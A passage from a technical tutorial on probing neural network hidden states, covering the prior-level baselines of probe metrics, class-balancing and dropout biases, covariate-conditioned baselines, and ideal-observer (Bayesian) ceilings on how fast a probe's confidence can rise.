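Some of this evidence comes from the "logit lens", which applies the model's own output layer to states at earlier layers and positions. It is in effect a shared probe that needs no fitting. In the three-input task it gave $s_2$ an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71 at the thought positions, where the fitted probes came close to 1. These values aren't strictly comparable, since the logit-lens values are averages over all layers and test inputs. But we would expect the logit lens to give lower values if the model held $s_2$ partly in a form other than the one it uses for output.

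Keeping only the correct runs makes the map easier to read, but the probes then describe only successful calculations and cannot show where the failed ones went wrong. Near-perfect scores at all six thoughts also do not show whether the model keeps $s_2$ in one code throughout or uses a different code at each position, because each position has its own probe. Scoring each probe at the other five positions would answer that without fitting new ones.

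## What a probe outputs when it can read nothing

The step-2 probe in the running example has no evidence about $Z$ to read, but it still has to output a probability for every sequence. The best it can do is to give every sequence the same probability $q$ of being A. Since 70 per cent of the sequences are A, its expected log loss (another name for the cross-entropy) is

$$L(q)=-0.7\ln q-0.3\ln(1-q)$$

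The derivative is $-0.7/q+0.3/(1-q)$, which is zero at $q=0.7$. The loss there is 0.611 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms), compared with 0.693 at $q=0.5$ and 0.765 at $q=0.9$. A logistic probe outputs $q=0.7$ for every input when all its weights are zero and its constant $b$ is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85.

The probe therefore outputs 70 per cent for A on every sequence, which carries no information about any particular sequence. If A and B were equally common, a probe with nothing to read would output 50 per cent, and a well-calibrated 70 per cent would mean that its input contained some information about the variable.

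*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines the entropy of a family of models, such as all logistic probes, as the lowest expected log loss that any member can reach with no input. The usable information in an input is the amount by which the input lowers that loss. For a step-$t$ probe, this is the prior level of the log loss minus the probe's loss. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) estimates the no-input loss for large language models by training the same model on empty inputs.

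### The prior level of each metric

Each metric has its own prior level. In the table, $\pi_k$ is the base rate of class $k$, and AUROC is the metric that earlier sections call AUC.

| Metric | Prior level | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | largest $\pi_k$ | 0.70 |
| Mean confidence in the top class | largest $\pi_k$ | 0.70 |
| Mean probability on the true class | $\sum_k \pi_k^2$ | 0.58 |
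| Log loss | $-\sum_k \pi_k\ln\pi_k$ | 0.611 nats |
| Brier score (two classes) | $\pi_A\,\pi_B$ | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The true class is A in 70 per cent of sequences, where the probe gives it a probability of 0.7, and B in the other 30 per cent, where the probe gives it 0.3. The mean true-class probability is therefore $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. A plot of this mean starts at 0.58, while a plot of the predicted class's probability starts at 0.70, even though the probe is the same and equally useless in both. A plot of the true-class probability for the B sequences alone would start at 0.30.

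The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability of A and the outcome, coded as 1 for A and 0 for B. Some authors sum the squared differences over both classes, which doubles the prior level to 0.42. AUROC is 0.5 because a constant output ties every pair of sequences, and a tie counts as half a success.

A score that looks good can be worse than the prior level. In *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure*, a study of patients in Vietnam, the best Brier score was 0.085, where 0 is perfect. Only 9.1 per cent of the test patients died, so predicting a 9.1 per cent risk for every patient would have scored 0.083.

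One way to avoid this mistake is to build the prior level into the score. The Python library scikit-learn does this for log loss with scikit-learn's *d2_log_loss_score*:

$$D^2=1-\frac{L}{L_0}$$

Here $L$ is the probe's log loss and $L_0$ is the log loss from always predicting the class proportions. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that matches $L_0$ scores 0, and one with a higher loss than $L_0$ scores below 0. In the running example, a log loss of 0.50 gives a $D^2$ of 0.18.

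An uninformative probe trained on a finite dataset fits some noise, so its weights are never exactly zero and its held-out log loss ends up a little above 0.611. Its accuracy can fall below 0.70, because whenever noise pushes the probability of A under 0.5, the probe predicts B and is right only 30 per cent of the time. Its average top-class confidence can also rise above 0.70, making it overconfident.

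### What moves the prior level

Experimenters often balance the classes when they fit a probe, so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. The "balanced" option in scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* multiplies each example's loss by $N/(K n_k)$, where $N$ is the number of training examples, $K$ the number of classes and $n_k$ the number of examples in class $k$. With 560 A sequences and 240 B sequences, the weights are 0.71 for A and 1.67 for B. The two classes then have the same total weight, and the best constant output is 0.5.

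On test data with the original base rates, this probe has a log loss of 0.693 and a Brier score of 0.25, both worse than the values in the table. Its accuracy is unpredictable because tiny chance deviations from 0.5 determine every prediction.

Balancing also changes what the probe outputs when it can read something. It lowers the log-odds of A by about 0.85 for every hidden state, so a state that justifies 90 per cent confidence in A gets only 79 per cent. Adding 0.85 back to the constant $b$ undoes most of the shift.

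*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect in simulated medical data. The training sets were balanced by discarding common cases, duplicating rare ones or adding synthetic ones. When the rare class made up 30, 10 and 1 per cent of the data, its log-odds were too high by at least 0.7, 2.1 and 4.5 in the median run. The calculation above predicts 0.85, 2.20 and 4.60. Balancing did not systematically improve AUROC, and refitting only the constant on the original data removed nearly all of the error. According to *Tipping the Balance* (2026), a later simulation study with several other learning algorithms also found that models trained without balancing were at least as well calibrated.

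Balanced weights are therefore mostly harmless if the experimenter reports only AUROC. An experimenter who reports confidence has to compare the confidence curve with 0.5 instead of the base rate.

The penalty on large weights can have a similar effect. The fitting formula given earlier penalises $w_t$ but leaves $b$ alone. However, one of scikit-learn's optimisers, liblinear, treats the constant as one more weight and shrinks it towards zero, which pulls the prior level towards 0.5. For a probe with nothing to read, the fitted constant solves

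$$b=CN\,\big(0.7-\sigma(b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $C$ is scikit-learn's setting for the penalty, with smaller values for stronger penalties. With 800 training sequences, the confidence in A is 0.699 at $C=1$, 0.63 at $C=0.01$ and 0.53 at $C=0.001$. If cross-validation picks a strong penalty at early steps and a weak one later, the average confidence in A can rise from 0.53 to 0.70 before the probe has read anything.

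Liblinear was the default solver for scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression* until version 0.22 and is scheduled for removal in version 1.12, according to the development documentation, so the problem mainly affects older code. An experimenter can check for it by replacing the hidden states with zeros and refitting the probe with the same settings. The probe then outputs the prior level that those settings produce.

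The prior level also changes if the training and test data have different base rates. Suppose 70 per cent of the training sequences are A but only half of the test sequences are. An uninformative probe still outputs 0.7 for A, so its accuracy is 0.50 and its log loss is 0.780, which is worse than the 0.693 it would get by outputting 0.5.

A probe that can read nothing has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the base rates, because its output is constant, but this holds only if all the scores come from one fitted probe. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) studies the case where an experimenter fits a new model for each held-out example and then pools the predictions. With seven A sequences and three B sequences, holding out an A leaves six As among nine, so a probe with nothing to read gives A a probability of 0.67. Holding out a B leaves seven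 As among nine, so the probability is 0.78. Every A sequence gets a lower score than every B sequence, so the AUROC is 0.

Real classifiers don't output the exact base rates, so the bias is smaller. On random features, Austin and colleagues got a mean AUROC of 0.23 from logistic regression and 0.48 from random forests, where a fair test would give 0.5. The bias shrinks when each fold holds out more examples. It disappears if every training set has the same class proportions, which the experimenter can ensure by stratifying the folds exactly or by dropping one random training example of the opposite class for each example held out.

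### When sequences end at different times

All sequences in the running example have eight steps, so the base rates are the same at every step. If sequences differ in length and length is related to $Z$, the step-$t$ probe trains and tests only on the sequences that are still running, and their base rate is

$$P(Z=A\mid T\ge t)=\frac{\pi_A S_A(t)}{\pi_A S_A(t)+\pi_B S_B(t)}$$

where $T$ is the length of a sequence and $S_A(t)$ and $S_B(t)$ are the shares of A and B sequences that reach step $t$. Suppose that all B sequences run to step 8, but many A sequences stop after step 5:

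| Step | 1–5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of A sequences still running | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Base rate of A among those left | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Prior level of accuracy | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Prior level of log loss (nats) | 0.611 | 0.679 | 0.693 | 0.625 |

The accuracy of a probe that can read nothing at any step would fall by 18 points between steps 5 and 7 and rise by 16 at step 8. On a plot, this could look like a network that loses information about $Z$ and then recovers it.

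The effect matters in practice for reasoning models, which write short solutions to easy problems and long ones to hard problems. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, tested how early a probe can predict whether the final answer will be right. The main model was Qwen3-8B, and the 1,500 problems came from MATH, a set of mathematics problems labelled by difficulty. Half were easy (levels 1 and 2), of which the model solved 85.1 per cent, and half were hard (levels 4 and 5), of which it solved 32.1 per cent. At ten points between 4 and 512 tokens, David pooled the final-layer states of the last four tokens and fitted a logistic probe with balanced class weights.

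After four tokens, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 0.76. Both stayed around 0.8 until about token 100 and then declined. By token 512, only 566 of the 1,500 runs were left, and most of these were on hard problems that the model got wrong. David attributes the decline to this change in the sample, because accuracy hardly changed over time within either the easy or the hard group. The limit of 512 tokens per run may have added to the skew, since a run that reached the limit may have ended without an answer.

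AUROC declined too. Its prior level doesn't depend on the base rates, but AUROC does depend on which pairs of runs are available to compare. From David's solve rates, about 73 per cent of the solved problems were easy and 82 per cent of the failed ones were hard, so a predictor that knew only whether a problem was easy or hard would have an AUROC of about 0.77. Once all the easy problems have dropped out, the same predictor gives every remaining run the same score, and its AUROC falls to 0.5.

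Dropout can't explain every decline of this kind. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) rebuilt David's probe for another reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, using public samples in which every run lasted at least 128 tokens. With the same runs at every point, AUROC still fell from 0.85 at token 4 to 0.59 at token 16. Bulut's explanation is that the earliest states still carry information about the problem text, and that this information fades from the most recent tokens as the model writes. This decline is much earlier and steeper than David's, so the two may well have different causes.

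The simplest remedy for a changing sample is to recompute the base rates at every step from the training sequences that haven't ended, and to plot the probe's score next to them. This corrects accuracy, log loss and confidence for the shifting base rate, but it doesn't help with AUROC or show whether the remaining cases are harder to read.

An experimenter can compare the same sequences at every step by using a fixed cohort, which contains only sequences that reach the last step of interest. The result then describes only long sequences. When David kept only long runs, the early AUROC stayed above 0.84, so the early signal didn't depend on the runs that finished quickly.

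The third remedy is to stratify, drawing a separate curve for each group, such as easy and hard problems. This keeps the short sequences, but each curve uses less data. At token 4, the AUROC within David's groups was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, below the overall 0.84.

### When the overall base rate is too weak a baseline

The drop within the groups points to a different weakness in the baseline. Even at a single step with no dropout, a probe can beat the base rates of $Z$ by reading something else that predicts $Z$, such as problem difficulty. Di Cicco's forecasts of code correctness had the same weakness.

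If $C$ is such a covariate, the conditional prior is

$$\pi_k(c)=P(Z=k\mid C=c)$$

The baseline is the best forecast from $C$ alone, without the hidden state. If $C$ has a few discrete groups, the experimenter can estimate the baseline from the class frequencies in each group of the training set. For a continuous covariate, a small logistic regression on $C$ is enough.

The overall solve rate on David's problems was 58.6 per cent, which gives prior levels of 0.586 for accuracy and 0.678 nats for log loss. Conditioning on the easy or hard label changes these to 0.765 and 0.524. The probe's accuracy of 0.76 at token 4 is well above the overall prior but no better than the conditional one. Its AUROC of 0.84 exceeds the 0.77 available from the label, and it separated right from wrong answers within each group. But each group still contains easier and harder problems, so a finer measure of difficulty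 might explain the rest of the probe's performance.

Bulut tested a finer measure on 192,315 solutions that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had written for 91,573 problems. The predictor scored each solution by the share of the model's other attempts at the same problem that were correct. It had no access to the solution or the question, and for 92 per cent of problems it had only one other attempt to use. Its AUROC was 0.873, slightly higher than that of David's probe.

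Repeated attempts also allow a more direct test, which is to compare successes and failures on the same problem. AUROC is an average over pairs of one success and one failure, so it splits into two parts:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both runs attempt the same problem. A predictor that uses only the problem gives both runs the same score, so its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5. With one attempt per problem, $\lambda$ is zero, and the pooled AUROC compares no attempts at the same problem.

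*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) applies this split to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many turns using tools. In its example, an agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. Scoring every run by its task's failure rate gives a pooled AUROC of 0.90, even though all runs of the same task get the same score.

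In their large datasets, more than 99.93 per cent of the pairs compared different tasks or different models. On 80,036 runs of a coding agent, scoring by failure rate had a pooled AUROC of 0.945 but a within-task AUROC of 0.500. A predictor that used features of the run, such as message lengths, error messages and choice of tools, had a lower pooled AUROC of 0.686 after five turns. Its within-task AUROC was 0.543, so it captured a little information about the run itself.

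They also fitted linear probes to the hidden states of two open models, each of which had attempted 500 programming tasks ten times. The probes used the last token the model had written after turns 1, 3, 5 and 10, at four layers. Within tasks, the average AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. Probes on the same states could identify the code repository almost perfectly, so the states did contain a lot of information about the task.

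A broken pipeline is an unlikely explanation, because the same procedure scored 1.000 on an artificial feature that encoded the outcome. For the model that averaged 0.513, the data were good enough to detect a within-task AUROC of about 0.554, but a true value of 0.53 could have been missed.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the signal from a run's visible behaviour grew as the run went on. They ruled out dropout as the cause by following a fixed cohort of 63,657 coding runs that all reached at least ten turns. Within-task AUROC in this cohort rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In another dataset, from a stronger agent, it stayed at about 0.5 through turn 20. Placing checkpoints at a fraction of the run's length also inflates early scores, because such a checkpoint carries information about the final length, which alone gave an AUROC of 0.614. One published method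 had an AUROC of 0.630 a quarter of the way through a run, but only 0.566 at a fixed turn with about the same amount of history.

Bulut's result for reasoning models is similar. The rebuilt probe with a pooled AUROC of 0.849 at token 4 had a within-problem AUROC of 0.496 on 22 problems with 256 attempts each. A probe trained across problems may learn difficulty and miss a weaker signal about the particular attempt, so Bulut subtracted each problem's average state and trained again. The new probe was still at chance at token 4 but reached 0.556 at token 32. Separate probes for each problem found a strong early signal in only three of the 22. In two of these, the failed attempts were several times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered with little reasoning.

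The same test isn't possible on David's data. David used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so a second attempt at a problem would normally repeat the first. The only available test is whether the hidden state improves on predictions made from the problem alone.

*Conditional probing* (2021) describes how to measure what a hidden state adds to a covariate. The experimenter fits one probe to the covariate with zeros in place of the hidden state, and another to the covariate and the hidden state together. The drop in log loss from the first probe to the second is the information the state adds. Subtracting the scores of probes fit to each alone would not measure this, because if the state and the covariate were equally predictive for different reasons, the difference would be zero even though the state added something new.

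*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports both kinds of test for whether hidden states predict a correct answer before the model states it. Across questions, the states added about 0.05 to the AUROC of a baseline that included features of the question, too little to be conclusive under the study's own rules. On 73 held-out pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same question, a probe scored 0.740. But in 78 per cent of a second set of 237 pairs, the right answer came later in the text than the wrong one. The probe may therefore have detected how soon the model was going to answer, which holding the question fixed doesn't control for.

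*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) likewise centres the states within each problem and keeps all attempts at a problem in the same fold. It then selects the layer with the highest AUROC and reports that same score, which puts the prior level somewhat above 0.5.

The choice of covariate depends on what the experimenter wants to credit to the network. Problem difficulty is a reasonable choice if the claim is about a particular attempt, but not if the question is whether the network represents difficulty at all. Conditioning on too much can also hide something the network has computed. In the running example, the counts of a and b from step 4 onwards contain all the information the symbols carry about $Z$. If the experimenter used these counts as the covariate, no hidden state could add information about $Z$, even if the network had kept a perfect count.

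## How fast confidence could rise: comparison with an ideal observer

A confidence curve starts at the prior level and can rise only as fast as the network receives evidence. An ideal observer, a calculation that applies Bayes' rule to everything the network has seen so far, gives the fastest possible rise. Without that comparison, a slow rise is hard to interpret, because the evidence itself may arrive slowly.

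### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose $Z$ is a fixed latent and the network has seen only $x_1,\dots,x_t$. Let $L_t$ be the expected log loss of the step-$t$ probe on new sequences. The entropy $H(Z)$ is the prior level of the log loss. Then

$$H(Z)-L_t\;\le\;I(Z;h_t)\;\le\;I(Z;x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The quantity on the left is the probe's gain over the base rates. It cannot exceed the information in the hidden state, because the log loss splits into two parts:

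$$L_t=H(Z\mid h_t)+\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Z\mid h_t)\,\|\,p_t(Z\mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

$H(Z\mid h_t)$ is the uncertainty about $Z$ that would remain for a reader who interpreted the hidden state perfectly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is never negative, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from that reader's. Since $I(Z;h_t) = H(Z)-H(Z\mid h_t)$, the probe's gain is $I(Z;h_t)$ minus the divergence.

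By the data-processing inequality, the hidden state holds no more information about $Z$ than the inputs it is computed from. The network can discard or rearrange that information but cannot add to it, even with internal random noise, as long as the noise is unrelated to $Z$.

This argument fails if information about $Z$ leaks into the hidden state by another route. For example, a recurrent state might carry over from an earlier sequence with the same cue, or the network might read each sequence in both directions. Information can also leak through the weights. If the network was trained on the labels of the sequences used for probing, it may have memorised some of them, as Xie and colleagues' monkey-reaching network probably did.

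A probe can also seem to beat the ceiling by chance, because the bound applies to expected log loss and the loss measured on a finite sample fluctuates. On 200 test sequences from the running example, the ideal observer's log loss at step 4 has a standard error of about 0.04 nats, so its measured gain would exceed the true ceiling by more than 0.04 nats roughly one time in six. Comparing the probe with the ideal observer on the same test sequences removes much of this noise.

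Agents might seem to need a more complicated ceiling, since their actions affect what they see. But Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, show that if a task $w$ is fixed at the start, its posterior is

$$p(w\mid\tau_{0:t})\propto p(w)\,p_0(x_0\mid w)\prod_{t'<t}P(r_{t'},x_{t'+1}\mid x_{t'},a_{t'},w)$$

Here $\tau_{0:t}$ is the record of states $x$, actions $a$ and rewards $r$. The agent's policy drops out because the agent chooses its actions without access to $w$, so the probability of each action given the history is the same under every task. If an expert who knew the task had chosen the actions, the actions themselves would be evidence about $w$.

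### The ceiling in the running example

The ceiling is zero for the first three steps. At step 4, the first informative symbol arrives, and Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A\mid a)=\frac{0.7\times0.8}{0.7\times0.8+0.3\times0.2}=0.903,\qquad P(A\mid b)=\frac{0.7\times0.2}{0.7\times0.2+0.3\times0.8}=0.368$$

The ideal observer therefore predicts A after an a and B after a b, and is right 80 per cent of the time. Its mean probability on the true class is lower:

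$$0.56\times0.903+0.06\times0.097+0.14\times0.368+0.24\times0.632\approx0.715$$

The four terms cover an A sequence showing a, a B sequence showing a, an A sequence showing b and a B sequence showing b. After step 4, only the counts of a and b matter. Each further a adds $\ln 4$, about 1.39, to the log-odds of A, and each further b subtracts the same amount.

| Step | 1–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
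| Best accuracy | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Mean probability on the true class | 0.58 | 0.715 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Mean probability of A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lowest log loss (nats) | 0.611 | 0.447 | 0.335 | 0.253 | 0.193 | 0.148 |
| Ceiling on the gain (nats) | 0 | 0.164 | 0.276 | 0.358 | 0.418 | 0.463 |

A probe with 0.79 accuracy at step 4 is almost as good as any probe could be, and an accuracy of 0.90 at that step would be a reason to look for a mistake. Even at step 8, the symbols provide only about three quarters of the 0.611 nats needed to identify $Z$ with certainty.

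For the sequence shown earlier, b a b a a b a a, the ideal posterior for A is 0.70 for the first three steps, then 0.903, 0.974, 0.903, 0.974 and 0.993. The dip at step 6 is the correct response to a misleading symbol, so a dip in the curve for a single sequence is not by itself a sign of forgetting.

### Why the average posterior stays at 0.70

The mean probability of A in the table never changes. At step 4, for instance, 62 per cent of sequences show an a and 38 per cent a b, and $0.62\times0.903+0.38\times0.368=0.70$. The same holds from any point in any sequence:

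$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t+1})\,\big|\,x_1,\dots,x_t\big]=P(A\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

The ideal observer's confidence in A is a martingale, meaning its expected next value equals its present value. If the observer expected the next symbol to raise its confidence in A, it should have raised that confidence already.

The average does change when sequences are grouped by their true label. At step 4, the mean posterior for A rises from 0.70 to 0.80 among A sequences and falls to 0.48 among B sequences. A plot of A sequences alone therefore climbs even though the overall average is flat.

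If a probe's mean probability of A over all held-out sequences drifts away from 0.70, something other than evidence is moving it. Sequences may be dropping out, the probe may be badly calibrated, or the test sequences may differ from the training sequences. This check is weak for separate logistic probes, because fitting an unpenalised constant forces the average probability on the training set to equal the base rate at every step. The held-out average will therefore be close to 0.70 whatever the hidden state contains. The check is more useful for a shared probe, whose average is not forced to match the base rate at each step.

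A stronger check is to follow individual sequences and test whether anything already seen predicts the next change in confidence. Suppose the hidden state holds only the current symbol. The probes at steps 4 and 5 then output 0.903 after an a and 0.368 after a b. These outputs are correct given the current symbol alone, and they average 0.70 at both steps. But among sequences at 0.903 in step 4, the mean at step 5 is only 0.765. An ideal observer's mean would still be 0.903, so the predictable fall shows that the state no longer holds the earlier symbol. An overconfident probe can produce a similar fall, so calibration needs checking first. If the symbol at step 5 predicts the change between steps 5 and 6, the evidence from that symbol became readable a step late.

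When the latent is fixed, more evidence can't lower the ideal observer's average probability on the true class, but a real probe's performance can get worse. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), probes read an agent's position on a grid with 39 walkable squares. Their most probable square was correct in 34.8 per cent of held-out cases before the model wrote its reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards. It was at most one step from the true square in 95.5 per cent of cases before and 60.8 per cent after. The reasoning adds to the context without moving the agent, so a lack of evidence cannot explain the drop. The model may still be able to retrieve the position from earlier tokens.

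### What a gap can mean

A probe can fall short of the ceiling for three common reasons: the network lacks the information, the network encodes it in a form the probe cannot read, or the probe had too little training data. Suppose the step-8 probe in the running example has a log loss of 0.30, when 0.148 is possible. If refitting it on five times as many sequences lowers the loss to 0.16, the problem was mostly too little data. If more data doesn't help but using a small neural network as the probe lowers the loss to 0.16, the problem was the form of the encoding. If neither helps, and probes at other layers and positions do no better, the network most likely lacks the information, though some other probe might still find it.

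The mismatch between a probe and the network's encoding can be mild. Logistic regression works best when the hidden state contains the log-odds of A as a linear feature. A network trained to predict the next symbol might instead store the probability of A, because it can compute the prediction directly from that. A logistic probe would then fall a little short of the ceiling even with unlimited data.

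If a probe's held-out score is above the ceiling by more than sampling error, the usual explanation is leakage. The experimenter should check whether the split kept sequences whole, whether the alignment revealed each sequence's length, and whether the network had trained on the labels. The ceiling may also be wrong. An ideal observer for real data depends on an assumed model of how the data arise, and a probe can beat an observer that uses a bad model.

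### Probing for $Z$ or for the posterior

The probes described so far learn from the true value of $Z$. Humplik and colleagues point out that this value is an exact random sample from the posterior given the sequence. Minimising log loss on the labels is therefore equivalent to minimising the KL divergence from the posterior, so a flexible enough model with enough data learns the posterior without anyone computing it.

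If the experimenter can compute the posterior, they can train the probe on it directly. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025) fits a linear probe by minimising the KL divergence from the true posterior to the probe's output. This removes the randomness of the labels, so the probe needs fewer sequences. It also makes a perfect score possible at every step. At step 4, for example, a probe for the posterior could output exactly 0.903 and 0.368, whereas no probe for $Z$ can beat 80 per cent accuracy.

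Probing for $Z$ and probing for the posterior can also lead to different conclusions about the same network. Suppose that by step 8 a network stores only which class is more probable. A probe for $Z$ reaches the best possible accuracy of 0.94, but its log loss is 0.203 instead of 0.148. A probe for the posterior does worse, because the state no longer distinguishes a posterior of 0.903 from one of 0.9996.

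*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of the difference in scoring. An agent looking for an object hidden under one of four cups has lifted two and found nothing. The correct belief is that either remaining cup may hide it. Scoring against the object's true location gives that belief half marks and a lucky guess at one cup full marks. The belief scores higher than the guess when the target is the exact posterior, which the paper's simulator computes at every step.

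A flexible posterior probe may do the Bayesian calculation itself. If the hidden state only lists the symbols seen so far, the probe can learn to count them. *When sufficiency is insufficient* therefore also fits an "input probe" to reconstruct the raw inputs from the same activations. If the input probe succeeds, the hidden state may only be a record of the inputs.

### Networks compared with exact beliefs

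Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a four-layer transformer to predict sequences of up to ten letters. The source was Mess3, a process that moves at random between three hidden states and emits A, B or C at each move. The latent variable here changes during the sequence, so the ideal observer has to follow a moving target. If $\eta$ is a row of three probabilities, one per hidden state, seeing the letter $x$ changes it to

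$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

The matrix $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of each move together with the letter $x$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add to 1. The possible beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle.

The researchers ran every possible input through the network and fitted one linear regression from the 64 final-layer activations to the correct belief, using all ten positions together. The regression reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004, a typical error of 0.02 in probability. It did about as well when fitted on 20 per cent of the data and tested on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among inputs, it mapped everything to the centre of the triangle. The regression has only 195 coefficients, so it could hardly have memorised the pattern. This shared probe shows that the network encodes beliefs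 in the same way at all ten positions, but it does not give a separate score for each.

Their second process emits two random bits and then their exclusive or. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about it, many of which lead to the same prediction for the next bit. Regressions on single layers could not recover these beliefs, but a regression on all the layers joined could. Distances between the reconstructed beliefs closely matched the true distances ($R^2=0.95$) and matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well ($R^2=0.31$). An experimenter who probed only the final layer would have found a large gap below the ceiling and might have concluded that the network had lost the information.

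Regression can detect a belief in the hidden state only if the belief is encoded in a form the regression can fit. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, instead estimated the mutual information between hidden states and beliefs, which covers any kind of encoding. They trained five kinds of recurrent network by reinforcement learning. In one task, the first observation indicates whether a treasure lies up or down at the end of a corridor, and the agent has to remember it for about 50 steps. The exact belief always assigns full probability to one of 102 states, so the mutual information can be at most $\log_2 102\approx6.67$ bits. The best networks reached an estimated 6.5 bits. For a corridor twice as long, the ceiling was 7.66 bits and the best estimates were around 7.0.

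Most of those bits concern the agent's position. With 51 positions and two possible cues, a network that tracked position perfectly but retained nothing about the cue would have $\log_2 51\approx5.67$ bits. If the estimate of 6.5 bits is accurate, the network therefore has at least 0.83 bits about the cue, out of a possible one. In the longer corridor, the same subtraction gives a lower bound of only about a third of a bit. The estimates pool all time steps, so they can't be used to tell when during the walk any information about the cue was lost.

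Lambrechts and colleagues also added random variables that did not affect the reward. During training, the hidden states came to carry more information about the belief over the relevant variables and less about the belief over the irrelevant ones. A gap below the ceiling may therefore mean only that keeping the variable did not help the network with its task.

A hidden state from which a belief can be recovered may also contain other information. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested for this by fitting maps between beliefs and hidden states in both directions. Their recurrent networks had learned to adapt to a new task within 20 steps, in ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks with known optimal solutions. The map from belief to hidden state is the stricter test. In the running example, 256 possible sequences lead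 to just six posteriors at step 8, so a state that lists all the symbols determines the posterior but can't be recovered from it.

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, applied the two-way test to six kinds of task. Agents trained only on reward often played almost optimally, but mapping the optimal beliefs to their recurrent states gave a large error. When the agents had an added module trained to predict the next observation and reward, a narrow layer of the network mapped closely to the optimal beliefs in both directions. In the hardest version of one task, where a tiger moves between two doors, only agents with this module came close to the optimal return. Beliefs could be decoded well even from untrained recurrent layers, because these layers kept more of the history than the beliefs require,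 so one-way decoding is weak evidence that a network has learned to compute a belief.

Studies of in-context learning address a similar question in transformers that must infer which task a sequence comes from. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ random processes in which the next symbol depends only on the current one. When $K$ was small enough for the network to memorise the processes, it averaged features of neighbouring symbols into a "task vector". Over training, this vector's information about the process grew towards $\log_2K$ bits, the entropy of $K$ equally likely processes (6 bits for 64 processes). Linear decoding suggested that the vector held the posterior over processes rather than the raw counts of symbol pairs.

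That growth happens over training, whereas *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) examines changes along the context. It describes hidden states as mixtures of task vectors, one per training task, and finds that the mixture weights approximately track the Bayesian posterior. The description fits less well at early positions, where the task is still uncertain. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) compares the entropy of a transformer's predictions with the exact Bayesian value at every position. After training on sequences of length 20, the two curves overlap almost perfectly up to that length, and the error grows smoothly on sequences of 30 and 50. This is close to comparing a probe's confidence with its ceiling, except that the confidence is measured from the model's output. Matching entropy is also a weaker result than matching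 predictions, because a model can have the correct entropy while giving the highest probability to the wrong symbol.

### When the ceiling is a forecast

For an outcome latent such as a language model's final answer, the best possible forecast from the text so far is the outcome distribution

$$o_t(y)=P(\text{answer}=y\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where the probability is over the random choices the model has yet to make. The entropy of this distribution is the lowest log loss that any probe can expect from that point.

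The experimenter can estimate $o_t$ by resampling. The method in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* keeps the text up to token $t$, generates many continuations, and counts their final answers. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) applied it to a three-billion-parameter Llama model. In one problem about the price of a book, the model wrote the word "loss" at token 114, and the resampled answers shifted sharply from the correct one, a 3 per cent profit, to a 3 per cent loss. A probe whose confidence jumped at that token would be tracking $o_t$.

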